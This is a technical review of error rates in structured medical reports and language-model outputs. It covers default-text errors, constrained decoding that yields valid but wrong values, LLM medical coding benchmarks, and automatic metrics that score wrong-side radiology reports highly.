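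This is good evidence that the design of a template matters, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes in the department. The reviewers counted only errors that arose between the radiologist's dictation and the finished text. If a radiologist misread a scan and dictated "left" for a problem on the right, the text matched the recording and the reviewers counted no error.

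*Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) used corrections as a rough measure of error. The study tracked every word that senior radiologists at University Hospital Basel added or deleted when they edited and signed 78,625 reports by residents. The body and chest imaging groups always used templates for the findings, while the other groups wrote prose. Seniors changed 0.2 words per report in the templated findings and 2.0 in the prose findings.

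Neuroradiology accounts for much of that tenfold difference, because seniors there changed 4.1 words per report in the findings. Without it, the prose groups average about 0.8 words, still four times the templated rate.

In the impression section, which every group writes in prose, the two template groups had 2.0 and 3.3 changes per report, within the other groups' range of 0.9 to 5.1. Their seniors evidently weren't reluctant to edit, so the low rate of changes in the templated findings probably reflects fewer faults, though it could also mean that seniors skim text that looks standard. Not every edit corrects a false statement, because seniors also add findings that the resident missed and move text between sections.

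The seniors most often changed the words "right", "left", "one" and "none". (In German, "one" and "none" are "eine" and "keine", which speech recognition easily confuses.) Vosshenrich and colleagues conclude that structured reporting does not affect these errors, but their counts support only the narrower claim that the four words made up a similar share of the edits in both formats. Templated findings had far fewer edits altogether. Seniors added "right" or "left" to the findings about 0.7 times per 100 reports in body imaging and 6.4 times per 100 in neuroradiology. Anatomy may partly explain this difference, because the brain has two similar halves and the liver does not.

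A menu that offers "right" and "left" rules out a misspelled side, but the wrong side is as easy to enter as before.

### Trials with less favourable results

In their review of 63 studies, Nobel and colleagues gave the highest grade of evidence to just one project, by Johnson and colleagues, published in 2009 with a follow-up in 2010. Residents reported brain MRI scans of patients with a possible stroke, using either ordinary dictation or a point-and-click system that built the sentences. According to the review, the system improved neither accuracy nor completeness. Applied Radiology's *Structured and templated reporting* says that accuracy decreased, and suggests that the limits of that particular software were partly to blame. The lack of improvement in completeness contrasts with the large gains from the pathology forms.

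The smaller studies in the review had mixed results. Lin and colleagues gave residents a checklist for CT scans of the neck, and the residents missed just as many fractures but fewer other findings. Powell and colleagues found that a checklist for scans of the face did not improve residents' accuracy. Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues tested a template for inflammatory bowel disease, and radiologists reported more of the key features, but their accuracy changed little.

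However, in *Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality*, two experienced supervisors judged residents' structured reports on leg artery scans to be significantly more factually accurate than their conventional ones. Supervisors also spent less time correcting the structured reports.

Lin's result may help explain the mixture. A doctor who orders a neck scan after an accident wants to know about fractures, so the resident looks for them with or without a checklist. The checklist helps with things the resident might not otherwise have looked for. The form also made little difference in the Dutch pathology reports to the items everyone already reported.

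| Study | What the researchers measured | What they compared the report with | Structured | Free text or earlier reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baranov and colleagues | Reports with every required item | A list of items | 97.0% | 56.4% |
| Schaad and colleagues | Mandatory items present | A list of items | 98% | 77% |
| Weimer and colleagues | Points for correct items, with gaps apparently scoring zero | Experts' master reports | 77.3% | 12.5% |
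| Hawkins and colleagues | Reports with an error beyond grammar | Recorded dictation | 26% | 33% |
| Vosshenrich and colleagues | Words changed in the findings, per report | The senior radiologist's version | 0.2 | 2.0 |

### How a complete form comes to be wrong

Default text is the best-documented cause of wrong statements in structured reports. An abstract in *The Proceedings of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting* (2019) gives the example of a report that reads "Uterus: No masses" for a woman who has had a hysterectomy. The false line is default text that the radiologist left unchanged. It passes checks for form and terminology because the field is filled in and the phrase is standard.

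In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why radiologists should review reports carefully*, a radiologist describes a similar mistake in an ultrasound report that came from a macro (a stored block of text). The radiologist had to explain the mistake to the patient's nurse practitioner and amend the report. According to the article, data on how often this happens are scarce.

The Cincinnati figures of 3.9% and 0.8% measure this error but probably underestimate it. Hawkins and colleagues counted a default statement only if it contradicted the dictated findings or impression. If the radiologist never mentioned the patient's hysterectomy, the line about the uterus contradicted nothing in the dictation, so they did not count it.

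Applied Radiology points out that nobody can tell from a pre-filled field whether the radiologist considered it or left it alone. Readers may well assume the radiologist considered it, because a default sentence always mentions the feature it covers. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) cites a survey in which half of the referring doctors thought that a radiologist might not have looked at a feature if the report did not mention it.

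This worry predates the software. Brady quotes the radiologist Friedman, who complained in 1983 that reciting normal anatomy was often "lip service, unaccompanied by appropriate eye movements".

One remedy is to leave the fields empty. This takes more time but makes the radiologist enter something, though a hurried radiologist can still enter "normal" without looking. *Perceptions of radiologists on structured reporting for cancer imaging*, a survey by a European imaging society, found that about half of the 114 users of structured reports worked with templates that had no pre-filled fields.

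Pick lists can cause a different error when none of the options fits. Sluijter and colleagues report that some pathologists found the forms inflexible, and note that pathologists sometimes need to express doubt about a diagnosis. Glienke and colleagues make a similar point about rare findings in radiology. If a form offers only "present" and "absent" and will not accept a blank, an unsure pathologist must enter a more definite answer than the evidence supports. For this reason, Schaad and colleagues argue against always blocking reports with unanswered items, even though allowing them makes perfect completeness impossible. Sluijter and colleagues say that free-text boxes help in most cases.

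None of these accounts measures how often a forced choice produces a false entry. The closest measurement is CHKS's count of English trusts where limits in the coding software caused mistakes. Researchers could estimate the rate in reports by giving pathologists the same slides with and without an "uncertain" option and comparing both sets of answers with an expert panel's.

A template may also draw the radiologist's eyes away from the scan. Someone who dictates prose can keep looking at the images while talking, but someone who clicks through menus has to look at the form. Applied Radiology warns that looking at the form reduces the time spent on the images and may disrupt the order in which the radiologist searches them. *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology* (Pinto dos Santos, Kotter and colleagues, 2023) lists the interruption of image viewing among the hurdles to wider use.

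Both publications raise this as a concern but do not measure how many findings radiologists miss because of it. The same effect could explain Johnson's disappointing result, since that system relied on pointing and clicking, but so could unfamiliarity with the software. Lin's checklist seems to have had the opposite effect, directing residents' attention to parts of the scan they would otherwise have passed over. The effect probably depends on whether the form reminds radiologists where to look or requires their attention while they are looking at the scan.

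### When a language model fills in the form

The radiologist or pathologist can write a prose report as before and have a language model transfer its contents to a template. This lets the doctor keep looking at the image while reporting, but even a correct transfer copies any mistakes the doctor made in the prose.

The percentage of correct fields can mislead here in the same way as the ultrasound score. Suppose a template has 20 fields, two of which are abnormal for a given patient. A model that enters "normal" everywhere gets 90% of the fields right but misses both abnormal findings. A useful evaluation would therefore give separate error rates for normal and abnormal fields.

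An evaluation would also have to treat findings that the prose does not mention as a separate case. If the doctor's report does not mention the spleen and the model enters "Spleen: normal", the entry is unsupported, although it will usually be true. An evaluator who marks it as correct because the patient's spleen is healthy would be rewarding the model for guessing. The correct entry is "not mentioned", and if the template lacks that option, the model has to guess or leave a gap.

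## How often are a language model's valid values and valid codes wrong?

When a language model fills in a template, it returns a set of named fields, each with a value. Most systems use JSON, a plain-text format for such sets, and a program can quickly test whether the JSON fits its schema. Developers can also stop the model from writing anything that doesn't fit, so a later form check finds almost no errors. Several evaluations from 2026 measured how often the values in such outputs are right.

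### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. In constrained decoding, a second program tracks which part of the schema the text has reached. Before each pick, it removes every token that would break the schema at that point and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100%. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule as

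p(token | text so far, schema) ∝ p(token | text so far) × 1[token is valid here],

where the last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for an invalid one. If a field takes a whole number, for example, only digits remain at the start of its value.

The filter uses the schema and the text so far, but not the source. Only the model's own probabilities reflect the source. If the model misreads a note and gives a high probability to a wrong value that the schema allows, the filter does not remove it.

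The filter can even introduce an error. Suppose a field for past illnesses accepts only "history of stroke" and "old fracture". Without the filter, a model reading a note about an old stroke would write "old stroke" 70% of the time, "history of stroke" 20% and "old fracture" 10%. The first word is therefore "old" 80% of the time, and the filter allows it because one permitted value starts with "old". The filter then blocks "stroke" as the second word, leaving only "fracture". As a result, the model writes "old fracture" 80% of the time, even though it gave "history of stroke" twice the probability of "old fracture" before filtering.

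Lee and colleagues call this filtering myopic because it checks only the next token. Choosing between complete values in proportion to their original probabilities would give "history of stroke" two times in three. Nobody can compute that choice exactly for realistic schemas, so researchers have developed approximations.

### Valid outputs with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 209 about document pages and 115 about recorded meetings. Each question came with a schema for the answer. The models received the pages and meetings as text transcripts, so the scores don't include mistakes in reading images or hearing speech. People wrote the *reference answers*, which the evaluation treats as correct, and a language model cross-checked them.

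The main score is value accuracy. If G is the set of fields in the reference answer, then

value accuracy = (number of fields in G where the model's value equals the reference value) / (number of fields in G).

In one record, one passage describes the film director Hal Ashby as American, another describes Ciro Ippolito as Italian, and the question is whether they have the same nationality. The schema requires six values: both names, both nationalities, a true-or-false answer and a line of reasoning. A model that enters "United States" instead of "American" has one of the six marked wrong, although the difference is harmless. If the line of reasoning is scored like any other field, as the formula implies, it will nearly always be marked wrong too, because two writers rarely explain something in identical words. Lists with the right items in a different order also lose points. Value accuracy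 therefore understates how many values are right in substance.

| Source | Best value accuracy | Model | Its share of schema-valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% |
| Document images | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% |
| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% |

Schema compliance was near perfect only on the text passages, where the median model produced valid output 97.5% of the time. On images and meetings, many models failed the schema in a tenth of cases or more. An output that fails the schema scores zero for its values, so invalid outputs account for some of the lost accuracy. Dividing value accuracy by the share of valid outputs gives a rough accuracy for valid outputs alone of 85% for text, 68% for images and 28% for meetings.

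Most of these answers have several fields, so the error rate is higher per answer than per field. On the text passages, GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but every value matched the reference in only 48.6% of answers, so about half its outputs were valid but differed from the reference in at least one value. In the coding audits, the error rate was also higher per record than per code.

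The meeting transcripts are long, at about 7,300 tokens on average, and speakers interrupt one another. Their schemas are also harder, with 98% in the most complex class, compared with 61% for the text passages. Differences in wording probably also explain some of the low score. Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 46.4% on the meetings, instead of 23.7%, under a measure that gives partial credit for shared words.

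Giving partial credit for shared words can favor a wrong value over one with a similar meaning. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35". The two phrases share "to" and "35", so the wrong age range gets about 57% of the credit. "United States" gets no credit when compared with "American" because they share no words.

Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, which sells one of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta. Their model came sixth overall and did not lead on any of the three sources, so the ranking doesn't look biased towards it. The Interfaze website has since added seven newer models to the ranking. Gemini-3.1-Pro raised the best text score to 84.5%, but none of the seven improved on the best image or meeting score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had overall value accuracies of 79.5% and 78.7%, slightly below GPT-5.4's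 79.8%.

All these runs had step-by-step reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it. Many developers use models this way for bulk extraction because it's cheaper, but reasoning might improve results on long meetings. The website's ranking also doesn't include the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

### Does forcing the format make the content worse?

In the main benchmark runs, the models saw the schema in the prompt but nothing enforced it. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues repeated the meeting questions for three models with the provider enforcing the schema, and value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Invalid outputs score zero, so accuracy can rise just because more outputs are valid. Among valid outputs alone, accuracy went from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 24.6% to 24.4% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and from 20.7% to 21.4% for GPT-5.4, so enforcement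 apparently made the content neither better nor worse.

It didn't guarantee the form either. GPT-5.4's share of valid outputs fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. One possible reason is the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. JSON that is cut off before its last bracket is invalid even if the filter worked correctly.

Small models gave a different result in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model attempted 1,000 short problems with known answers, such as two-step arithmetic or working out who holds a key after two swaps. In one condition, the prompt only asked for JSON. In another, constrained decoding enforced a schema with a single answer field. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while the share with correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

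Those accuracy figures include correct answers inside broken JSON, which ordinary software would reject. Splitting the outputs by validity gives a fuller account.

| Per 100 outputs | JSON only requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Invalid, with the right answer inside | 7.7 | 0 |
| Invalid and wrong | 30.8 | 0 |

For software that accepts only valid JSON, the number of usable right answers hardly changed, while the number of wrong answers that got through rose by about 80%. When the software rejects an output, the operator knows to try again, but a valid wrong answer goes straight into the next system.

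The left-hand column also shows that a form check would barely separate wrong outputs from right ones. Applied to the outputs generated without enforcement, it would flag 38% of the wrong ones and 39% of the right ones. About 80% of the outputs that passed would be wrong, roughly the same share as among all outputs. The results varied by task, and in arithmetic the invalid outputs were right more often than the valid ones (43% against 10%).

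Enforcement lowered answer accuracy for two of the three models and raised it for the third. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20 percentage points and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 12. SmolLM2-1.7B gained about six points, because it was bad at producing JSON on request. Its share of outputs that were both valid and right rose from about 3% to 19%, as calculated from Ray's averages. Its accuracy also changed when Ray ran it with different serving software, so the size of the gain may differ on other systems.

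The clearest evidence that enforcement can do harm comes from a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. The output was valid every time in both conditions, so differences in validity can't explain the drop.

One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. With enforcement, the model produced an entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. The schema accepts any whole number of at least 1 as a duration, so 180 passes, and a calendar program would book a three-hour meeting. All 104 failures under enforcement had a wrong duration, and in 102 of them it was the only mistake.

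A stricter schema would catch some of these errors. A maximum of 120 minutes would reject the entry for Leo, but it would also reject real three-hour meetings and still accept 60 minutes in place of 30. Someone has to compare each entry with the request to find such errors reliably.

Ray doesn't explain why the duration field was affected so much more than the others. Errors that concentrate in one field suggest a specific fault in how this model and this decoder interacted, which a different model might not have. Qwen2.5-3B, a somewhat larger model, also fell from 39.0% to 23.7% on the short problems.

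### The request or the filter

A drop in accuracy could come from the filter or from asking the model for a format at all. Lee and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing free text, a prompt that asks for a format, and the same prompt with the format enforced. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON and three other formats. Six of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and had 3 to 32 billion parameters.

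These six averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Asking for the format therefore lowered the average more than enforcing it did. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but didn't improve the answers. Lee and colleagues recovered answers from broken outputs before scoring them, so failures to read the JSON don't fully explain the loss.

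Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, and sometimes gained some. Enforcing a format did cause one large drop in accuracy, of 59 percentage points, when GPT-5.4-nano had to answer mathematics questions in XML, another structured format. The model had begun filling the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which satisfies the schema but doesn't answer the question. It lost no accuracy in JSON, perhaps because its developers had trained it for that format.

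Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the cause. On 200 school-level mathematics problems, the effect of asking three open-weight models for JSON ranged from a 3.4-point drop in accuracy to a 5.7-point gain. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The effect of requiring a format depends on the model and the task, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Asking for JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 9 points on Lee's competition mathematics but raised it by 4 on Verma's easier problems. Lee and colleagues found that right answers most often turned wrong when the format made the response much shorter or much longer than the model's free-text answer. Hard problems need more written working, so a format that cuts the working short should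 do more harm on them. That would explain some of the difference, though neither study tested it directly.

Scoring may also explain some of it. A request for JSON can raise a score just by making the final answer easier for the scoring program to find. Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B outputs with three different rules for extracting the answer and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. Verma also measured an apparent 27-point loss from formatting, then traced it to a setting that had cut off the model's free-text answers.

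Verma's tests of tool calls are closer to the calendar task. A tool call is a structured request to a program, such as a weather service, that names a function and gives its inputs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time even without the schema enforced, and they chose the right function and inputs in about 55% of cases with or without it. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%, probably by fixing calls that were right but badly formatted.

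When none of the available functions suited the request, Mistral-7B correctly refrained from calling one only 46% of the time. In the other cases it called one anyway, and a form check would accept the call because a schema doesn't specify whether the model should call a function at all.

| Test | Valid outputs before and after enforcement | Right answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ray, three small models | 61.5% → 100% | 19.7% → 11.0% |
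| Ray, calendar entries | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, six open-weight models | 55.7% → 92.2% | 57.3% → 55.7% |
| Verma, tool calls by Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% |
| Verma, tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% |

Enforcement helps most when a model often produces the right answer but can't put it in valid JSON. It helps little when the model already writes valid JSON, and may make the values less accurate, so a developer should measure how many values are correct with and without it. If enforcement lowers accuracy, the model can answer in free text first and put the answer into the format in a second step. This was more accurate than answering in one step in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons, and less accurate in two. The second step roughly doubles the number of tokens the model processes.

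Most of these tests require reasoning, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects when a model only has to copy facts from a document. That fits the results on the meeting transcripts, where enforcement barely changed the accuracy of valid outputs.

### Language models as medical coders

Medical coding is an extreme case of structured output, since a single field can take any of tens of thousands of values. Early chatbots often gave codes that failed even the terminology check. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes from the records of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Each model received the official description of a code and had to give the code. This is easier than real coding, because there's no patient record to interpret. The best model, GPT-4, gave the exact code 33.9% of the time.

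About 18.5% of GPT-4's wrong codes did not exist, and another 12.7% were headings too general for billing. The remaining 69% were real, billable codes for something else. A terminology check would have rejected about 31% of the wrong codes. If it passed all the right ones, the share of wrong codes would have fallen from 66% of all codes to about 57% of those that passed.

The check would have caught about 65% of the errors made by Llama 2, a much weaker model, because more of its wrong codes were invented or unbillable. Judging by these two models, a better model makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them are valid codes.

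GPT-4 did much better on common codes. It got 75.5% exactly right in a sample of 200 that Soroush and colleagues weighted by how often the hospitals used each code. None of the models could look anything up, though human coders do so routinely and later systems allow it.

According to HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), an article on a trade site for coders, a 2026 study in the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons* had ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini code 90 patient charts from three kinds of hand surgery. The models got 91.5% of procedure codes right but only 23.9% of diagnosis codes.

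The most common error in the diagnosis codes was in laterality, the side of the body. Carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at the wrist, has the code G56.01 for the right arm, G56.02 for the left, G56.03 for both and G56.00 for an unspecified side. A check against a list of valid codes would pass all four. The procedure codes for these operations do not include the side, which goes in a separate modifier, and this probably explains much of the gap between diagnosis and procedure codes. The study also covered only three operations, so there were few procedure codes to confuse.

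A prompt that stressed laterality improved the diagnosis codes. HCC Buddy gives a figure of 40%, but it's unclear whether accuracy rose to 40% or by 40%. These models were several generations old when the study appeared, so the results are better evidence of the kind of error than of how often it happens now.

### A system that cannot produce an invalid code

Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, built the terminology check into the model's selection of codes. The model first chooses chapters of the ICD-10-CM tree based on a hospital discharge summary, then chooses among their subdivisions, level by level, until it reaches billable codes. At each level the software rejects any choice that is not on the list it has just shown the model, so the final output contains only billable codes.

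They score it with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the system's codes that are in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference codes that the system found. If P is precision and R is recall, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When the system had to choose among the 50 most common codes, its F1 was 0.709. Across all 15,761 codes in the data, its F1 was 0.527, with a precision of 56.5% and a recall of 49.3%. So about 43% of the codes it assigned did not match the reference and it missed about half of the reference codes, and a terminology check would detect none of these errors.

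The tree did help. The best of three older systems that score every code separately reached an F1 of 0.483 on the full set, and the other two scored below 0.2. All three also choose only from a fixed list of codes, so the improvement came from how the new system searches the list rather than from the validity of its output.

The search can also go wrong early. The correct code for the clinic patient with the old stroke, Z86.73, is in the chapter for health status and history. A system that opens only the chapter on circulatory diseases cannot reach it, but can reach the wrong code, I63.9. In the tests, the system found 80% to 83% of the right chapters but only 49% of the exact codes on the full set, so most of the losses occurred further down the tree.

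The model has only 4 billion parameters and was trained on only 5,000 summaries. The reference codes came from hospital bills and are known to be incomplete, so some of the codes counted as errors may be correct. In one case, the bill listed high cholesterol but the discharge summary never mentioned it, so no system that reads only the summary could have found that code.

### Current models

Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026), a benchmark from an evaluation company, is a better guide to what the leading models can do. It contains 2,755 records of hospital stays, with discharge summaries and progress notes. Two certified coders coded each record independently and then resolved their disagreements. As of 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 63.57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 59.06%.

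Newer models are not reliably better at assigning codes. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.49%, below the much older GPT 5.1 at 52.73%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.80%, almost 14 points below Claude Opus 5. General ability evidently doesn't determine how well a model assigns codes. Some of these differences may reflect how many secondary diagnoses each model lists.

In most errors, the model missed a diagnosis that the coders had listed. The best models did poorly even when Vals AI compared only the broad category of each code, so slightly wrong codes within the right category were not the main problem. Such codes were the main problem in the hand-surgery charts, but those patients came in with one obvious complaint, while a patient in hospital may have a dozen conditions across many pages of notes.

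Accuracy also fell sharply for mental disorders and for the health status chapter, which includes the codes for past illnesses. Coding the old stroke is therefore difficult for language models as well as people.

Human labels are not always better than a model's. In *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Procedure Extraction in Orthopedic Surgery*, 14 models sorted 800 operative notes into 74 types of procedure and outperformed an administrator's labels by up to 10 points. Picking among 74 types is much easier than assigning full codes, but the result shows that a model's error rate should be compared with that of the person who would otherwise do the work.

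### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose a patient has hypertensive heart disease without heart failure (I11.9) and type 2 diabetes without complications (E11.9). A model returns I11.0 and E11.9, which wrongly records heart failure. The model's score depends on how the evaluator counts.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole set of codes must match | 0% |
| Each code counts separately (F1) | 50% |
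| Partial credit for shared branches of the code tree | 87.5% |
| Only the first three characters of each code must match | 100% |

Requiring the whole set of codes to match is the strictest rule, and it gets harder to meet as the number of codes grows. A coder who gets each code right 69% of the time will get all four codes of a complex case right only about 23% of the time, if errors on different codes are independent.

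A July 2026 study in *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery – Global Open* tested procedure coding on 120 operative reports, counting a report as correct only if the whole set of codes was right. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026) reports that three general models coded 21.7% to 35.8% of the reports correctly, compared with 42.5% for a team of professional coders. On reports with four or more codes, the professionals' rate was 22.5%. Hospital audits find much higher accuracy, at least partly because they check one code at a time. The coders in this study also couldn't ask the surgeon questions, which they would normally do.

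A specialised tool called ProCode scored 86.7%. Six of the study's eight authors have ties to the company that makes it, and the test cases came from the company's data, so an independent test could well give a lower figure.

Giving partial credit for shared branches raises the tree-walking system's F1 from 0.527 to 0.623. A code and its neighbour share every level of the tree except the last, so I11.0 in place of I11.9 earns three quarters of the credit. Singh, Torres and colleagues report both figures, and the gap between them shows that many of the wrong codes are close to the right ones in the tree. The higher figure alone would hide errors like the added heart failure.

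Scoring by category can hide even more. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of medical language models to predict the category of a patient's main diagnosis. An earlier version of the paper reported 87.69% "strict" accuracy and 91.45% "medical" accuracy, according to HCC Buddy's *An AI hit 91% predicting ICD categories* (2026). Medical accuracy also counts wrong predictions as correct if they are clinically related to the right answer. In the paper's example, a prediction of sepsis for a patient with a urinary tract infection counts as correct because both belong to a category of infections.

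Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, while most urinary infections are minor. Medicare Advantage also pays insurers extra for a patient with a sepsis code, but not for one with a urinary infection code.

The choice of categories may hide more errors than the lenient rule does. The study merged the ten most frequent main diagnoses into seven categories, and the infection category contains two codes, one for sepsis and one for urinary infection. If the classifier chooses only among the seven categories, as HCC Buddy describes, it never has to distinguish these two conditions, and even the strict score can't detect a confusion between them. The lenient rule raises the score by 3.76 percentage points, or about 77 of the 2,047 test patients. Liu and Zhang advised reading the medical score alongside the strict score and the recall for each category, and noted that the task leaves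 out much of real coding.

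## Why do automatic scores rate wrong radiology reports highly?

Diagnosis codes are easy to compare because they either match or they don't. A radiology report is free text, and two radiologists can describe the same scan in quite different words. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, now draft these reports, and developers want to test them on thousands of scans. Radiologists can't read that many drafts, so a program usually compares each draft with a reference answer, the report a radiologist wrote for the same scan, and returns a score.

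### Four ways to compare two reports

Suppose the reference report reads "No pleural effusion. Small right pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air there, which can make the lung collapse. One model writes "No pleural effusion. Small left pneumothorax," which puts the air on the wrong side of the chest. Another correctly writes "Tiny collection of air in the right pleural space, without fluid."

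Word-overlap scores favour the wrong report because it shares five of its six words with the reference, while the correct one shares two of its eleven. ROUGE-L, a score from research on text summaries, uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words and the texts have m and n, the score is 2L/(m + n). The wrong report gets 10/12, or 0.83. The correct one gets 2/17, or 0.12, because its two shared words, "right" and "pleural", come in the opposite order in the reference, so only one counts. BLEU, from machine translation, counts shared runs of up to four words. It gives the wrong report 0.54 and the correct one zero, because the correct one has no two neighbouring words in common with the reference.

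**Embedding similarity.** BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "tiny" gets some credit for matching "small". But "left" and "right" also get similar numbers, because people use them in the same kinds of sentence.

**Matching of clinical terms.** For RadGraph F1, a program extracts the body parts and observations from each report, whether each observation is present or absent, and how the terms relate. It then calculates F1 the same way as for codes. If it extracts five terms from the reference ("pleural", "effusion", "small", "right" and "pneumothorax"), the wrong report matches four of them and scores 0.80 if relations are ignored. The correct report matches only "right" and "pleural" and scores about a third.

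**Error counting.** Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to read both reports and list the differences. It sorts errors into six types, such as a false finding, a missing finding or a wrong location, and decides whether each could change the patient's care. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors),

or zero if no findings match. If the model reads the example correctly, the wrong report has one matched finding and one error, so it scores 0.50. The correct report scores 1.

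| Score | Wrong side | Correct, in other words |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.54 | 0 |
| RadGraph F1, terms only | 0.80 | about 0.33 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 1.00 |

GREEN is the only one of these that ranks the two reports correctly, but matching normal findings can inflate its score. If the reference and the wrong report both listed the same eight additional normal findings, the wrong report would have nine matches and one error and would score 0.90, even though it still put the air on the wrong side.

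### How closely the scores follow radiologists

Researchers usually test such a score on ReXVal, a public dataset in which six radiologists compared 50 reference reports with four candidates each and counted the errors in every candidate. They then check whether the score ranks the 200 candidates as the radiologists did, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

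In Ostmeier and colleagues' comparison, τ was 0.35 for BLEU, 0.49 for BERTScore, 0.56 for ROUGE-L, 0.57 for RadGraph F1 and 0.63 for GREEN. Excluding ties, this means BLEU ordered about 68% of the pairs as the radiologists did, and GREEN about 82%. Even the crude scores partly agree with the radiologists, because a report that differs from the reference in most of its findings will also differ in most of its words.

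GREEN's error count agreed with the radiologists much better than its score did. When Ostmeier and colleagues added up all the errors the model listed, τ rose to 0.79, close to the 0.81 they report for agreement between the radiologists. Comparing the count with the score doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, since the score leaves out minor errors and the radiologists' totals include them. Still, dividing by the number of matched findings seems to lose much of what the model found.

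ReXVal also has limits as a benchmark. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, calculated how well the six radiologists agreed on each type of error. For significant errors, the average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, and for insignificant errors some were slightly negative. The radiologists also gave no reasons, so nobody can tell from the data why a radiologist considered an error significant.

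### Dangerous changes and harmless ones

Li and colleagues built a more direct test. They had a language model rewrite 70 chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as location, size or negation. The change was clinically significant in 200 of the resulting pairs, such as a 3 cm mass becoming 8 cm, and harmless in the other 200, such as "mass" becoming "lesion". Clinicians checked every pair. A good score should be low for the first group and high for the second.

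| Score | Average with a significant error | Average with a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

The first four scores were higher for the dangerous reports than for the harmless ones, and GREEN hardly distinguished them.

The design exaggerates this reversal. In the pairs with significant errors, Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text, so that the error was the main difference. In the harmless pairs they often kept only the altered passage, so that a score couldn't be high just because the rest of the report was the same. One wrong word in a long copied report lowers a word-overlap score only slightly, while rephrasing a sentence that stands alone lowers it a lot. The design also affects GREEN, because one wrongly flagged error in a single-sentence report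 can bring its score to zero. We therefore can't infer from these figures how often the scores rank real reports the wrong way round, but they do show that the amount of unchanged text can affect a score more than the seriousness of the change.

The same study tested whether scores fall as errors get worse, from changes of style up to a report that contradicts itself. All the scores rose at two of the four steps, from a trivial factual slip to a single significant error and from several significant errors to a contradiction. Each level had only four reports, and Li and colleagues attribute both rises to how much text the rewriting changed.

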